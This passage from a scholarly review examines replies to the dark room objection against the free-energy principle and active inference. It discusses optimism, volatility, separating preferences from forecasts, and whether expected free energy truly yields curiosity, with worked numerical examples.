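Fisher and Hohwy also think the dark room objection is easy to dismiss, since not every model has darkened rooms among its expected states, but they dislike the appeal to optimism. In psychology, an optimism bias is a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. The mechanism that Van de Cruys and colleagues describe works the same way whatever the agent expects, so an agent that expected gloom could make gloom come true. An agent that went into the dark room would also have done so because it expected to find its usual states there, and Fisher and Hohwy see nothing optimistic in seeking out dull states. If they are right, "optimistic" describes the expectations that get people out of dark rooms but doesn't explain why people have those expectations and not others.

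Their own explanation relies on volatility, the world's tendency to change in ways that are hard to predict. They suggest that agents believe volatility increases with time, so any belief loses precision as it ages. An agent sitting in the dark becomes less and less sure of its surroundings, even though nothing has happened. Eventually it moves somewhere else to regain its confidence, and later it has to move again. The agent is also optimistic, in that it believes the next place may keep it safe for a while and learns more from its brief successes than from its many losses. Hohwy and others have used the same idea of fading beliefs to model binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception alternates between them although neither picture changes.

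An advantage of this explanation over the others is that it also applies to pleasant rooms, since confidence fades anywhere. But each quiet hour in a dark room is evidence that the room does not change. An agent that learned from that evidence would come to expect less volatility there and have less reason to leave. It could also regain its confidence by checking the room it is in, which is often easier than moving. Fisher and Hohwy's explanation therefore keeps the agent moving only if its belief in volatility survives a long run of contrary evidence. The glucose example also relies on a belief that persists despite contrary evidence.

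### The Homeostatic Room

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond to the appeal to optimism with the Homeostatic Room, a dark room with a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat that keeps the temperature comfortable, and whatever else the body requires. If the states an agent expects are those that keep its body in balance, as Hohwy has written, this room should be ideal for an agent that minimizes surprise. But Sun and Firestone think a person would be unlikely to stay.

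The Homeostatic Room, a human version of the pleasant, monotonous room in the lizard example, removes hunger and thirst as reasons for leaving. Suppose the preferred distribution covers only temperature, blood sugar and the like. Every reading in the room then stays near its most probable value, so average surprise is about as low as it can be. Replacing average surprise with the divergence doesn't create a reason to leave either, because the equipment could let the readings vary exactly as much as the body prefers.

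Sun and Firestone rely on intuition here and report no experiment, but their point does not require that everyone would leave. If even one healthy person left while every bodily reading was in its preferred range, something other than those readings would have to explain why.

They offer their opponents a way out. Perhaps people are optimistic about more than their bodies and also predict which friends they will see and which hikes they will take. A person with these expectations would find the Homeostatic Room surprising and go out to meet people. That solves the problem of the room, but the account has now moved a long way from where it started. Body temperature has a healthy range that a physiologist can measure before anyone asks what the person will do, so an expectation about it can predict behaviour. It is much harder to find such an independent check on an expectation of hiking. (Sun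 and Firestone also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only because the agent already desires the outcome, which is a different charge.)

Constant, Friston and Clark (2024), in *Cultivating creativity*, accept part of the criticism. They still think the original objection neglects the body's demands and the fact that many creatures minimize error over long periods. But they say that the intuition behind it is "not completely misplaced", and that an agent of this kind can escape a dark room only if its beliefs imply that it should. They call what remains the enlightened room problem, which is how a predictive system could seek out anything truly different from what it already knows. An agent that expects friends and hikes will leave the Homeostatic Room to look for them, but those expectations give it no reason to look for anything else.

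## Why act instead of revising the expectation?

Suppose an agent in a dark room expects a full stomach but gets hungry. It can remove the mismatch by going out to eat or by coming to expect hunger. Revising the expectation takes less effort and exposes the agent to no predators. If agents could always do this, even one that at first found the dark room surprising would get used to it and stay.

### Klein's argument from hunger

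In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, Klein says that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, but that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". If an animal's only aim is to predict its signals, a hunger pang that it predicted correctly leaves no error to correct. Such an animal meets its aim as well by starving as by digesting a meal, provided it predicts either one correctly. Even an animal that expects to be fed will leave the room only if it keeps that expectation as its hunger grows.

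Klein concludes more broadly in *What do predictive coders want?* that attempts to solve the problem with predictions alone are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. A simple prediction such as "I eat when I am hungry" would make an animal leave the dark room, but it is false of anyone who diets or fasts. To make it accurate, a theorist has to list the circumstances in which hungry people don't eat, and that list soon becomes unmanageable.

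Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain where the intractability comes from. Agents often have to rank several possible actions. An agent that assigns both values and probabilities to outcomes can compare the actions directly, but an agent with only predictions needs a separate prediction of what it will do under each combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, and no animal could store a prediction for each. Twenty values, one per condition, would be easy to store and add up. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of values, because they can simply be added only when the conditions don't interact, and a good generative model can also cover many cases with a few general rules. The argument is therefore strongest against an agent that has to store its predictions one by one.

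Defenders might reply that a brain that only reduces prediction error is at least a simple machine. Klein compares it to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Such a machine can work with very few states and symbols, but only if its inputs are coded in a very complicated way. Similarly, a brain with a single process might need extremely complicated predictions.

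In *Predictive Processing*, a letter posted online but not published in a journal, Klein (2020) adds an objection about speed. In the standard models, only errors travel up the hierarchy, so someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant has to work out what it is from the mismatch with what they predicted. Suppose there are 1,024 things it could be, and the error signal shows only whether a guess is right or wrong. Finding the answer takes about 500 guesses on average, whereas a signal that identified the animal directly would need only ten bits. A richer error signal would be faster, but if it were rich enough to identify the elephant, there would be no point in sending the prediction as well. Klein grants that error signals work well for some tasks, including motor control, but notes that an answer that arrives eventually is no use when a lion is approaching. His objection applies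 to any brain that sends only errors upward, even one that has desires, so it bears less directly on the dark room problem than the argument about conditional predictions does.

### From a prediction to a movement

Defenders have an account of how a prediction can move a body. Clark, in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, treats the desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it now. The prediction is false at first, and drinking makes it true. For a simple movement such as reaching for the glass, the steps are:

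1. The brain predicts the signals it would get from the muscles and joints if the hand were already at the glass. These are proprioceptive signals, which carry information about the body's position.
2. The hand is still at the person's side, so the actual signals differ from the predicted ones.
3. The brain gives the prediction high precision and the incoming signals low precision, so the mismatch does not correct the prediction.
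4. Reflex arcs, the nerve pathways behind reflexes, contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction.

On this account, proprioceptive predictions replace motor commands, as Wiese (2017) explains in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*. Not everyone who thinks that minds minimize prediction error accepts this account. In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance raises several problems for the mechanism and proposes that action prevents errors instead of removing errors that predictions have created.

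The mechanism explains how a prediction of reaching makes the arm reach, but not why a thirsty person predicts reaching for water. Clark's answer, as Junker and colleagues describe it, is that desires are counterfactual predictions about what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. They differ in form and timescale, from the next second to the next decade, and their precision relative to other predictions determines how strongly they motivate action. On this view, a single state is like a belief because it predicts the consequences of an action, and like a desire because it tends to bring them about.

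Junker and colleagues object that precision cannot settle a choice between two equally attractive options if the predictions are equally precise, as in the traditional example of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay. They consider the reply that random noise would break the tie, but think this amounts to denying that such ties exist. A theory with beliefs and desires faces the same problem when two options have exactly equal value, so the objection gives no reason to prefer such a theory. Junker and colleagues suggest that breaking the tie may take an intention, a third kind of state that some philosophers do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

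### How far precision protects an expectation

In the earlier thermometer example, a reading of 35 degrees lowered an expectation of 37 degrees by 1.8 degrees when the expectation had low precision, but by only 0.2 degrees when it had high precision.

But a creature in the cold gets more than one reading. Suppose it treats its temperature as a fixed quantity and uses each new estimate as its next expectation. If the original expectation is $k$ times as precise as a single reading, then after $n$ independent readings of 35 the precision-weighted average is

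$$\mu_n = \frac{37k + 35n}{k+n}.$$

| Precision of the expectation, relative to one reading | After 1 reading | After 10 readings | After 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 35.20 | 35.02 | 35.00 |
| 9 | 36.80 | 35.95 | 35.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.00 | 37.00 | 37.00 |

The expectation that barely moved after one reading has been almost completely revised after a hundred. Even the last one falls to 36 after a million readings, which takes about eleven and a half days at one reading a second. High precision therefore only delays the revision. For an expectation to last a lifetime, it must either have enormous precision or be exempt from learning.

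There is some evidence that the brain contains predictions that resist revision. *The Predictive Brain as a Stubborn Scientist* (Yon, de Lange and Press, 2019) contrasts the usual picture of the brain as an ideal scientist, who revises hypotheses to fit the data, with recent models in which some predictions resist change. *Stubborn predictions in primary visual cortex* (Yon, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) compares this idea with models in which people track how precise their expectations are and use this to decide whether to update them. According to Birkbeck, the college where Yon works, past experience continued to shape activity in people's brains when the world began to change. This supports stubborn predictions in vision, but it doesn't show that such predictions can drive action, because a person can have an outdated expectation about what they will see without acting on it.

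An agent must also revise some of its expectations, or it would never learn. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that agents learn when to update and when to act, and that their expectations about this are also part of the generative model. The choice depends largely on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the state it predicts. They give the example of a child who sees herself as a maths whiz. The belief works as a goal while she thinks she can live up to it, but if she discovers that she is not very good at maths, she revises it as she would any other belief.

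This makes the account more realistic, but much of the explanation now depends on precision. Junker and colleagues worry that theorists may describe an agent that adjusts its own precisions as it sees fit, which would explain a person's choices by the choices of a smaller agent inside the person. A learned rule for setting precision avoids this if someone can state the rule without mentioning what the agent wants.

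### Seeing the plate while reaching for the pizza

A prediction that resists revision also interferes with perception. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) describe precision as zero-sum, since giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A prediction therefore can't be both a desire and a belief that responds to evidence at the same time. One state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it around the mug. The proposed solution is to reduce perception of the movement until the prediction has come true. But people can watch their movements as they make them, and they correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Yon, Heyes and Press see no straightforward way to reconcile these abilities with the proposed solution.

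Schwarz makes the same point in *The lure of free energy* with the example of reaching for a slice of pizza. To do this, a person needs to know where the pizza is, where their arm is and what lies in between. If their brain represents the pizza as already in their mouth, it is hard to see how they manage to pick it up from the plate. Klein agrees that it would be absurd if people acted by hallucinating their goals, but notes that an agent could instead predict its actions. It could then accurately represent both the problem and its progress towards solving it. For example, an agent can predict "I drink when I am thirsty" without believing that it has already drunk.

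Another possibility is that the spinal cord uses predictions that are briefly false while the visual system keeps an accurate picture of the room. Yon, Heyes and Press accept that some levels of the hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true at every level.

### Contaminated water

A prediction about action avoids the hallucination, but it still has to hold despite contrary evidence. Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, draws on the philosopher David Lewis's view that any values can go with any beliefs. Junker and colleagues set out the argument with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction can make a thirsty person drink only if it holds when they go without water. Otherwise, after several hours of thirst without a drink, the person could resolve the error by giving up the prediction. But a person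 who learns that the water is contaminated should stop drinking it, so the same prediction must be both unrevisable and revisable.

One solution is to write the exception into the prediction, as in "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated". But people also refuse water during a religious fast or a hunger strike. Sun and Firestone ask how such exceptions could get into a prediction that evidence cannot change, given that nobody is born knowing about fasts. They add that after enough exceptions, the prediction only describes what people do without explaining it. The same list of conditions made Klein's earlier argument about intractability hard to answer.

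Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that the prediction about drinking was always revisable. On their view, its precision changes with the circumstances, and news of contamination lowers it. This allows for learning, but it requires the news to lower the precision of "I drink" while several hours of thirst do not, even though both are evidence that the person will not drink. The obvious difference is that contamination makes drinking harmful and thirst makes it more urgent, and the defender needs a way to express that difference using only predictions.

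A more promising reply is to hold a different prediction fixed. The person firmly expects to be hydrated and healthy, and works out from this what to do about the glass. Sun and Firestone object that "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to act on. This is a fair objection to an agent that moves directly from prediction to action, but it is weaker against one that can plan, because that agent can compare what would happen if it drank with what would happen if it waited. But to make the comparison, it has to consider the possibility that it will be ill, without giving up its expectation of health or assuming that it won't be ill.

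### Pessimistic predictions

Sun and Firestone also describe cases in which people predict something and then try to prevent it. Someone going out for the evening knows from experience that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. We would naturally say that they believe they will drink too much and want not to. But if a confident prediction makes people act to fulfil it, this one should make them drink more, and their friends, who now predict it too, should encourage them.

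Likewise, investors who expect a stock-market crash don't try to cause one, and people who expect their candidate to lose don't campaign for the opponent. Defenders such as Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precise predictions about one's own body are particularly suited to producing action, and predictions about share prices or elections aren't about the body. This answer helps less with the drinker, whose prediction is about lifting glasses to their own mouth.

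A defender could say that the drinker's prediction is too vague to engage the muscles, since it doesn't specify when they will lift which glass. But the intention to take less cash is just as vague when they form it at home, and it does lead to action. A defender could also say that the drinker is sure of the prediction but gives it little precision. Precision would then measure how strongly a prediction drives action, which is what most people mean by how much someone wants the predicted outcome, rather than how confident they are that it will happen.

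Sun and Firestone consider two other replies. The first is that people may not know their own predictions, so that someone who says they will drink too much really predicts that they will not. This requires people to be surprisingly ignorant of their own minds, and someone who predicted a sober evening would have no reason to take less cash. The second is that the prediction may be a disjunction, such as "I will drink too much, or I will prevent it by bringing less cash". The theorist then has to explain why the person brings less cash, when drinking too much would also make the prediction true.

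Clinical cases support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Yon, Heyes and Press mention people with addictions who expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. A defender can reply that "I will take the drug" and "I will not enjoy it" are predictions about different things, and that only the first is precise enough to drive action. This reply is harder to apply to the person who takes steps against drinking, because that person's prediction and wish are about the same event.

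### Separating preferences from forecasts

These difficulties mostly disappear if the agent keeps its preferred distribution $p^*(o)$ separate from its forecast $q(o)$. Klein's hunger argument then no longer shows that the agent will stay in the dark room, because hunger can be improbable under $p^*(o)$ even when the agent forecasts it with certainty. Coming to expect hunger changes only the forecast, so it does not lower the average surprise under $p^*(o)$.

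The same separation deals with the contaminated water. In this example the preferred probabilities stay the same throughout, and only the forecast for drinking changes when the agent hears about the contamination:

| Outcome | Preferred probability | Surprisal (nats) | Forecast if it drinks, before the news | Forecast if it drinks, after the news | Forecast if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
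| Healthy, no longer thirsty | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Healthy, still thirsty | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ill | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0 |
| **Average surprise (nats)** | | | **0.20** | **3.26** | **2.41** |

Before the news, drinking has the lower average surprise, so the agent drinks. Afterwards it waits. The forecast can change with the evidence because it no longer has to drive action, and the agent needs no list of exceptions. The same kind of table would work for the evening out. If drinking too much has a preferred probability of 0.05, and taking less cash lowers the forecast probability of drinking too much from 0.8 to 0.2, average surprise falls from 2.41 to 0.64 nats. The agent can leave most of its cash at home because it is sure that it would otherwise drink too much.

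Junker and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which an agent that prefers to see red explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. A stubborn single-distribution agent could not do this, because it would have to keep expecting red to keep seeking it.

Storing preferences and forecasts separately is not enough if the agent updates both in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and others, in which agents learn their preferences by counting what they observe, and imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Since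 preferences and forecasts follow the same evidence in this model, they tend to converge, and the agent gradually loses the ability to expect one thing and prefer another. Someone who decides to begin a religious fast still expects water to relieve their thirst, so if they did not already care about fasting, something in their preferences has to change, and counting past meals will not change it.

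Separating the distributions makes it harder to explain the mind with one kind of state. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that desires and predictions do not essentially differ. That may be true of their mathematical form, since $p^*(o)$ and $q(o)$ are both probability distributions, but the agent revises $q(o)$ to fit the world and uses $p^*(o)$ to decide how to change the world. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive-processing theorists must either keep a single kind of state and leave parts of human action unexplained, or explain more by giving the agent preferences that it does not treat as forecasts.

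For Yon, Heyes and Press, the choice also affects how much of nature the theory can unify. One can describe a brain, a bacterium or a birch tree as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to improve the fit, but only some of these systems compare possible futures. The separated version therefore divides animals that plan from everything else that persists. Schwarz thinks this version is much more plausible and much less revolutionary. Perception brings the agent's beliefs closer to what the evidence supports, and action brings the world closer to the agent's goals. The two tasks have similar mathematics but minimize different quantities.

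## Does the value of information lead the agent out?

An agent that keeps its forecasts separate from its preferences can compare staying in the dark room with leaving it. According to the second main reply to the dark room objection, the chance to learn something by leaving can be reason enough to go. This reply contradicts the fourth premise, that staying does not increase the agent's later surprise. It could also explain more than the first reply, because an agent that values learning has a reason to leave a pleasant room as well as a dark one.

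### From variety to information

In 2013, Schwartenbeck and colleagues explained exploration with an entropy term that rewards varied outcomes, whether or not they are informative. A television showing random static produces a new picture every moment, but nobody learns anything from it. An agent that values varied outcomes has as much reason to watch the static as to look out of the window.

The 2012 article *What is value* deals more directly with information. It points out that steady sensations indicate steady surroundings only if the sensations accurately reflect those surroundings. In a dark room, an animal's eyes send the same signal whether or not a snake has come in. The article concludes that agents must also keep their uncertainty about hidden states low, which they do through prior beliefs about how to use their sense organs.

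Others started from learning. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, treat exploration as a way for an animal to gather data that reduce its ignorance of its environment, and they base their theory on the information it is still missing. In 2013 they proposed that an agent should maximize mutual information, which measures how much two things reveal about each other. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* applies this measure to hidden states and the observations that a course of action $\pi$ would produce:

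$$I(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[q(o,s \mid \pi)\,\|\,q(o \mid \pi)\,q(s \mid \pi)\big] = H[q(o \mid \pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the variety of the observations minus the variety that would remain if the agent already knew the hidden state. In the dark room both terms are zero, so there is no information to gain. For the static both terms are large but equal, so they cancel. The difference is large only when the observations vary with the hidden state. Statisticians use the same quantity to choose the experiment expected to give the most information about competing hypotheses.

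However, mutual information does not account for preferences. An agent that maximized only it would leave the dark room, but might never eat. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston and colleagues, 2015) combined the two in a score called expected free energy.

### Expected free energy and its two forms

An active-inference agent of this kind calculates the expected free energy of each course of action at each future step, adds up the steps, and favours the course with the lowest total. For a single step,

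$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln p^*(o,s)\big].$$

Here $q(s \mid \pi)$ is the agent's forecast of the hidden state, and the average is over the observations and states it forecasts. The last term extends the preferred distribution to hidden states. It is usually $p^*(o,s) = p^*(o)\,q(s \mid o,\pi)$, where $q(s \mid o,\pi)$ is the belief the agent would hold after observing $o$. Substituting this gives the first standard form:

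$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}.$$

Pragmatic value is high when the agent expects observations it prefers, and its negative is the average surprise used in earlier sections. Epistemic value is the expected information gain, which is how far an observation would move the agent's belief about the hidden state, averaged over the possible observations. This average equals the mutual information above.

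The second form follows from Bayes' rule, which implies that $q(s \mid o,\pi)/q(s \mid \pi) = p(o \mid s)/q(o \mid \pi)$. Replacing the first ratio with the second gives

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the divergence between what the agent forecasts and what it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observation if it knew the hidden state, so it is high when the agent watches television static or looks through fog. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove step by step that the two forms are equal.

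Average surprise is entropy plus divergence, and epistemic value is entropy minus ambiguity. Expected free energy is average surprise minus epistemic value, so the entropy cancels, leaving divergence (the risk term) plus ambiguity. Expected free energy therefore offsets the surprise of varied observations only to the extent that they are informative. The score that Schwartenbeck and colleagues used in 2013 has the risk term but not the ambiguity term, so it doesn't distinguish a window from static.

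### A creature that has never looked outside

Suppose a creature has always lived in a dark room. Its preferred distribution gives "darkness" a probability of 0.5, "food" 0.25 and "no food" 0.25. It believes there is a 0.5 probability of food outside. If it stays, it will observe darkness whether or not there is food outside, but if it leaves, it will find out.

If the creature stays, its average surprise is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it learns nothing, so the expected free energy of staying is also 0.69 nats. If it leaves, its average surprise is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but whatever it sees will move its belief from even odds to certainty, an information gain of ln 2. The expected free energy of leaving is therefore ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the two options tie.

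With any weaker preference for darkness, the creature leaves. If darkness has a preferred probability of 0.4 and the other two outcomes 0.3 each, staying scores 0.92 and leaving scores 0.51, where lower is better. The creature leaves only to find out whether there is food, because it prefers "food" and "no food" equally.

The value of information also helps with a problem from the first reply. The creature that gave darkness a probability of 0.3 and each of ten lit scenes 0.07 went to the dark room because its preference for light was spread over ten scenes. If it thinks it is equally likely to find any of the ten outside, leaving has an average surprise of 2.66 nats and an information gain of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Subtracting the gain from the surprise leaves 0.36 nats, compared with 1.20 for staying, so the creature goes out.

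In the first example, suppose that whether there is food outside never changes, and that the creature has gone out once and found some. It would learn nothing from a second trip, so leaving now scores the full 1.39 nats against 0.69 for staying, and the creature stays in. Many agents of this type choose among courses of action at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-G}$. Such an agent would still go out one time in three, but by chance rather than out of curiosity.

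Fog keeps the creature in as well. If what it sees outside is right only nine times out of ten, the trip is less informative and more ambiguous:

| Option | Average surprise | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leave, state unknown | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leave in fog, state unknown | 1.39 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
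| Leave, state already known | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Curiosity therefore gets the creature out only while there is something to learn, and in a changing world there can keep being more to learn. Suppose darkness has a preferred probability of 0.45 and the other two outcomes share the rest, and that each day there is a 10 per cent chance that food appears where there was none or disappears where there was some. Staying scores 0.80 nats. The day after a trip, the creature is still fairly sure of what is outside, and leaving scores 0.97. Leaving scores 0.82 on the second day and 0.74 on the third, which is lower than staying, so the creature goes out every third day to check. But it will hardly ever go out once it learns that its surroundings hardly ever change, like Fisher and Hohwy's agent.

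### Does minimizing free energy make an agent curious?

The second reply defends surprise minimization only if epistemic value follows from minimizing free energy. If epistemic value is added separately, the agent has a second aim besides minimizing surprise.

The usual argument that the free-energy principle requires an organism to minimize expected free energy goes back to Friston and colleagues' 2015 paper. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) sets it out as a reductio. By the principle, everything about an organism changes to minimize free energy, including whatever determines its choices. If an organism did not expect its choices to minimize free energy in the future, it would choose courses of action that failed to do so, and it would not be the kind of system the principle describes. Since the future is uncertain, the organism must minimize the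 free energy it expects.

Millidge and colleagues object to the last step, because it assumes that expected free energy is the free energy an agent should expect. They think a proper extension of free energy into the future should keep two of its properties. It should measure the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its generative model, and it should never be smaller than surprisal, so that reducing it also keeps surprisal down. They propose a quantity that has both, the free energy of the future:

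$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln p^*(o,s)\big].$$

The free energy of the future differs from expected free energy only in its first term, which uses the agent's belief after the observation instead of its forecast before it. Information gain then takes the place of the complexity term in ordinary free energy, so the free energy of the future penalizes information gain, while expected free energy rewards it. Subtracting the information gain from the free energy of the future gives exactly the expected free energy, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is in expected free energy "by construction".

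They also show that expected free energy is a bound in the wrong direction. It is average surprise minus a quantity that cannot be negative, so when the agent's inference is accurate it is never more than average surprise. An agent can lower it by increasing the gap between the two. The creature that leaves its room for the first time does this, since its expected free energy is 0.69 nats but its average surprise is 1.39. (When inference is poor, the error can outweigh the information gain and restore the bound. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, because good inference reduces the error and curious agents seek information.)

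The paper's argument that extending free energy into the future does not produce curiosity seems right. Its stronger claim, that this actively discourages exploration, depends on how one splits the free energy into terms. The paper's appendix shows that when inference is exact, the free energy of the future is average surprise. For the creature above, leaving then scores 1.39 nats in both clear weather and fog, although it would learn nearly twice as much in clear weather. Such an agent is more indifferent to information than averse to it, but it still stays in the dark, which is enough to defeat the second reply.

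Millidge and colleagues accept a practical defence of the epistemic term. Exploring makes the agent do worse at first but better later, and as the agent learns, the information gain shrinks towards zero and expected free energy approaches average surprise. But they note that the same argument is ordinarily used to justify adding an exploration bonus to any other objective. A second defence derives expected free energy from the steady state that a living system maintains. In their view, this moves the problem to a different kind of free energy, which also needs justifying. They allow that a derivation might exist in continuous time, where the free-energy principle was first formulated.

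They also suggest a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between everything the agent forecasts and everything it prefers:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(o,s \mid \pi) - \ln p^*(o,s)\big].$$

This contains the same information gain as expected free energy. It also reduces to ordinary free energy once the agent has an actual observation, so the agent can use one objective for perceiving and planning. But it equals expected free energy without the ambiguity term, which leaves only the risk. The table shows what this means for the creature:

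| What the agent minimizes, assuming exact inference | Stay | Leave | Leave in fog | Leave, state known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future (average surprise) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Expected free energy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Free energy of the expected future (risk) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

With the replacement, the creature is as willing to go out in fog as in clear weather, and would be just as willing to watch static. A reward for uncertain observations exactly offsets the loss of information. Millidge and colleagues describe this reward as an additional exploratory term. Their proposal has a clearer origin than expected free energy, but it brings back the agent that matches its preferences and values variety whether or not it learns anything.

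### Later attempts to justify the score

Despite the criticism by Millidge and colleagues, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still defines expected free energy as the variational free energy an agent expects to incur by following a course of action. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs and says that planning emerges when the agent is given a prior that favours paths with low expected free energy. It justifies using expected free energy on the grounds that it combines Bayesian decision theory with the optimal design of experiments. That is a good reason to build an agent that minimizes expected free energy, but it doesn't show that anything that minimizes free energy must be such an agent.

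Champion and colleagues start with four formulas that researchers use for expected free energy and ask whether a single definition can produce all of them. They use separate distributions for the observations an agent's model predicts and those the agent prefers, because the literature writes $P(o)$ for both. The predicted distribution changes as the agent learns, whereas the preferred one usually stays fixed, so a derivation that swaps them can go wrong without anyone noticing. The earlier question of whether there are one or two distributions comes up again here, and the algebra requires two.

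If Champion and colleagues define expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity, they can recover all four formulas, but the two that use preferences over hidden states are only upper bounds on the other two. There is also a restriction on what the agent can prefer. In their example, an observation has a probability of 0.6 in one hidden state and 0.4 in the other, and the agent wants to make it 80 per cent of the time. No mixture of the two states can produce it more than 60 per cent of the time, so solving for the probabilities of the preferred states gives 2 and −1, which are impossible. The two standard forms above remain equal without the assumption that causes this problem. Champion and colleagues report that nobody has yet justified the risk-plus-ambiguity definition. A second definition has a known justification, but it yields only two of the four formulas, neither of which is the one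 with pragmatic and epistemic value.

A more recent line of work leaves ordinary free energy as the objective and changes the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) says this restores the theory's alignment with the free-energy principle. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a paper with the same title, add three "epistemic priors" to the agent's generative model. These make the following more probable:

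- plans that could lead to many different states;
- states that produce predictable observations;
- observations that would teach the agent about unknown features of its world.

The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then the sum of the expected free energy of the agent's plans, a penalty for changing its beliefs, and a constant.

Nuijten and colleagues simulated a maze in which a cue shows which arm holds a reward. Their agent visited the cue in all 200 runs with these priors and in none without them, and they conclude that the priors are necessary for reliable information seeking. That is true of the agents they compared, which planned each move according to their location and could not plan to base a later move on what the cue showed. An agent that could plan to take whichever arm the cue points to would visit the cue even without the priors, because doing so would help it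 get the reward.

This work answers part of the criticism by showing that planning with expected free energy can be written as minimizing a variational free energy, so the agent can perceive and plan by the same kind of process. But it does not show that an agent that minimizes free energy has to be curious, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the three priors to produce that result. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* takes this kind of step openly, noting that curiosity influences what people do and representing this as a prior belief that informative courses of action are more probable.

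Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, find that the epistemic priors aren't enough for proper planning either. An agent that reasons backwards from reaching its goal tends to assume good luck. In a dark room, it might assume that it will be fed and infer that somebody will bring food to the door. Removing this "optimistic inference" requires a separate correction, which *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had already expressed in terms of free energy. The correction penalizes uncertainty about which action the agent will take in each state, so the agent has to commit to a policy and can't rely on chance to make up for a poor one. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) also uses both the priors and the correction.

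According to Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, minimizing free energy without either correction gives a standard method of control that has no drive to explore. In their view, everything specific to active inference comes from the choice of corrections. This agrees with Millidge and colleagues on the point that matters for dark rooms, which is that the theorist chooses to include the information term.

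### How far ahead does the agent look?

The same issue underlies a 2020 exchange. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied to Sun and Firestone that leaving a dark room may raise prediction error temporarily but reduces it in the long run. An agent that has to keep surprise low over a long period must learn about its world, so it has to be curious now. They add that the epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" and that nobody has to add them separately.

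Three of this letter's four authors also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which the letter cites. The letter and the paper can be reconciled if "the formalism" means expected free energy, since the epistemic term follows once an agent adopts that score. But then Seth and colleagues don't explain why an agent that minimizes surprise should adopt it. They do say that different free-energy scores lead to different predictions, and that experiments could show which score best describes agents leaving dark rooms. This would be a reasonable way to choose a score, but it treats curiosity as something to discover about an agent rather than a consequence of minimizing surprise.

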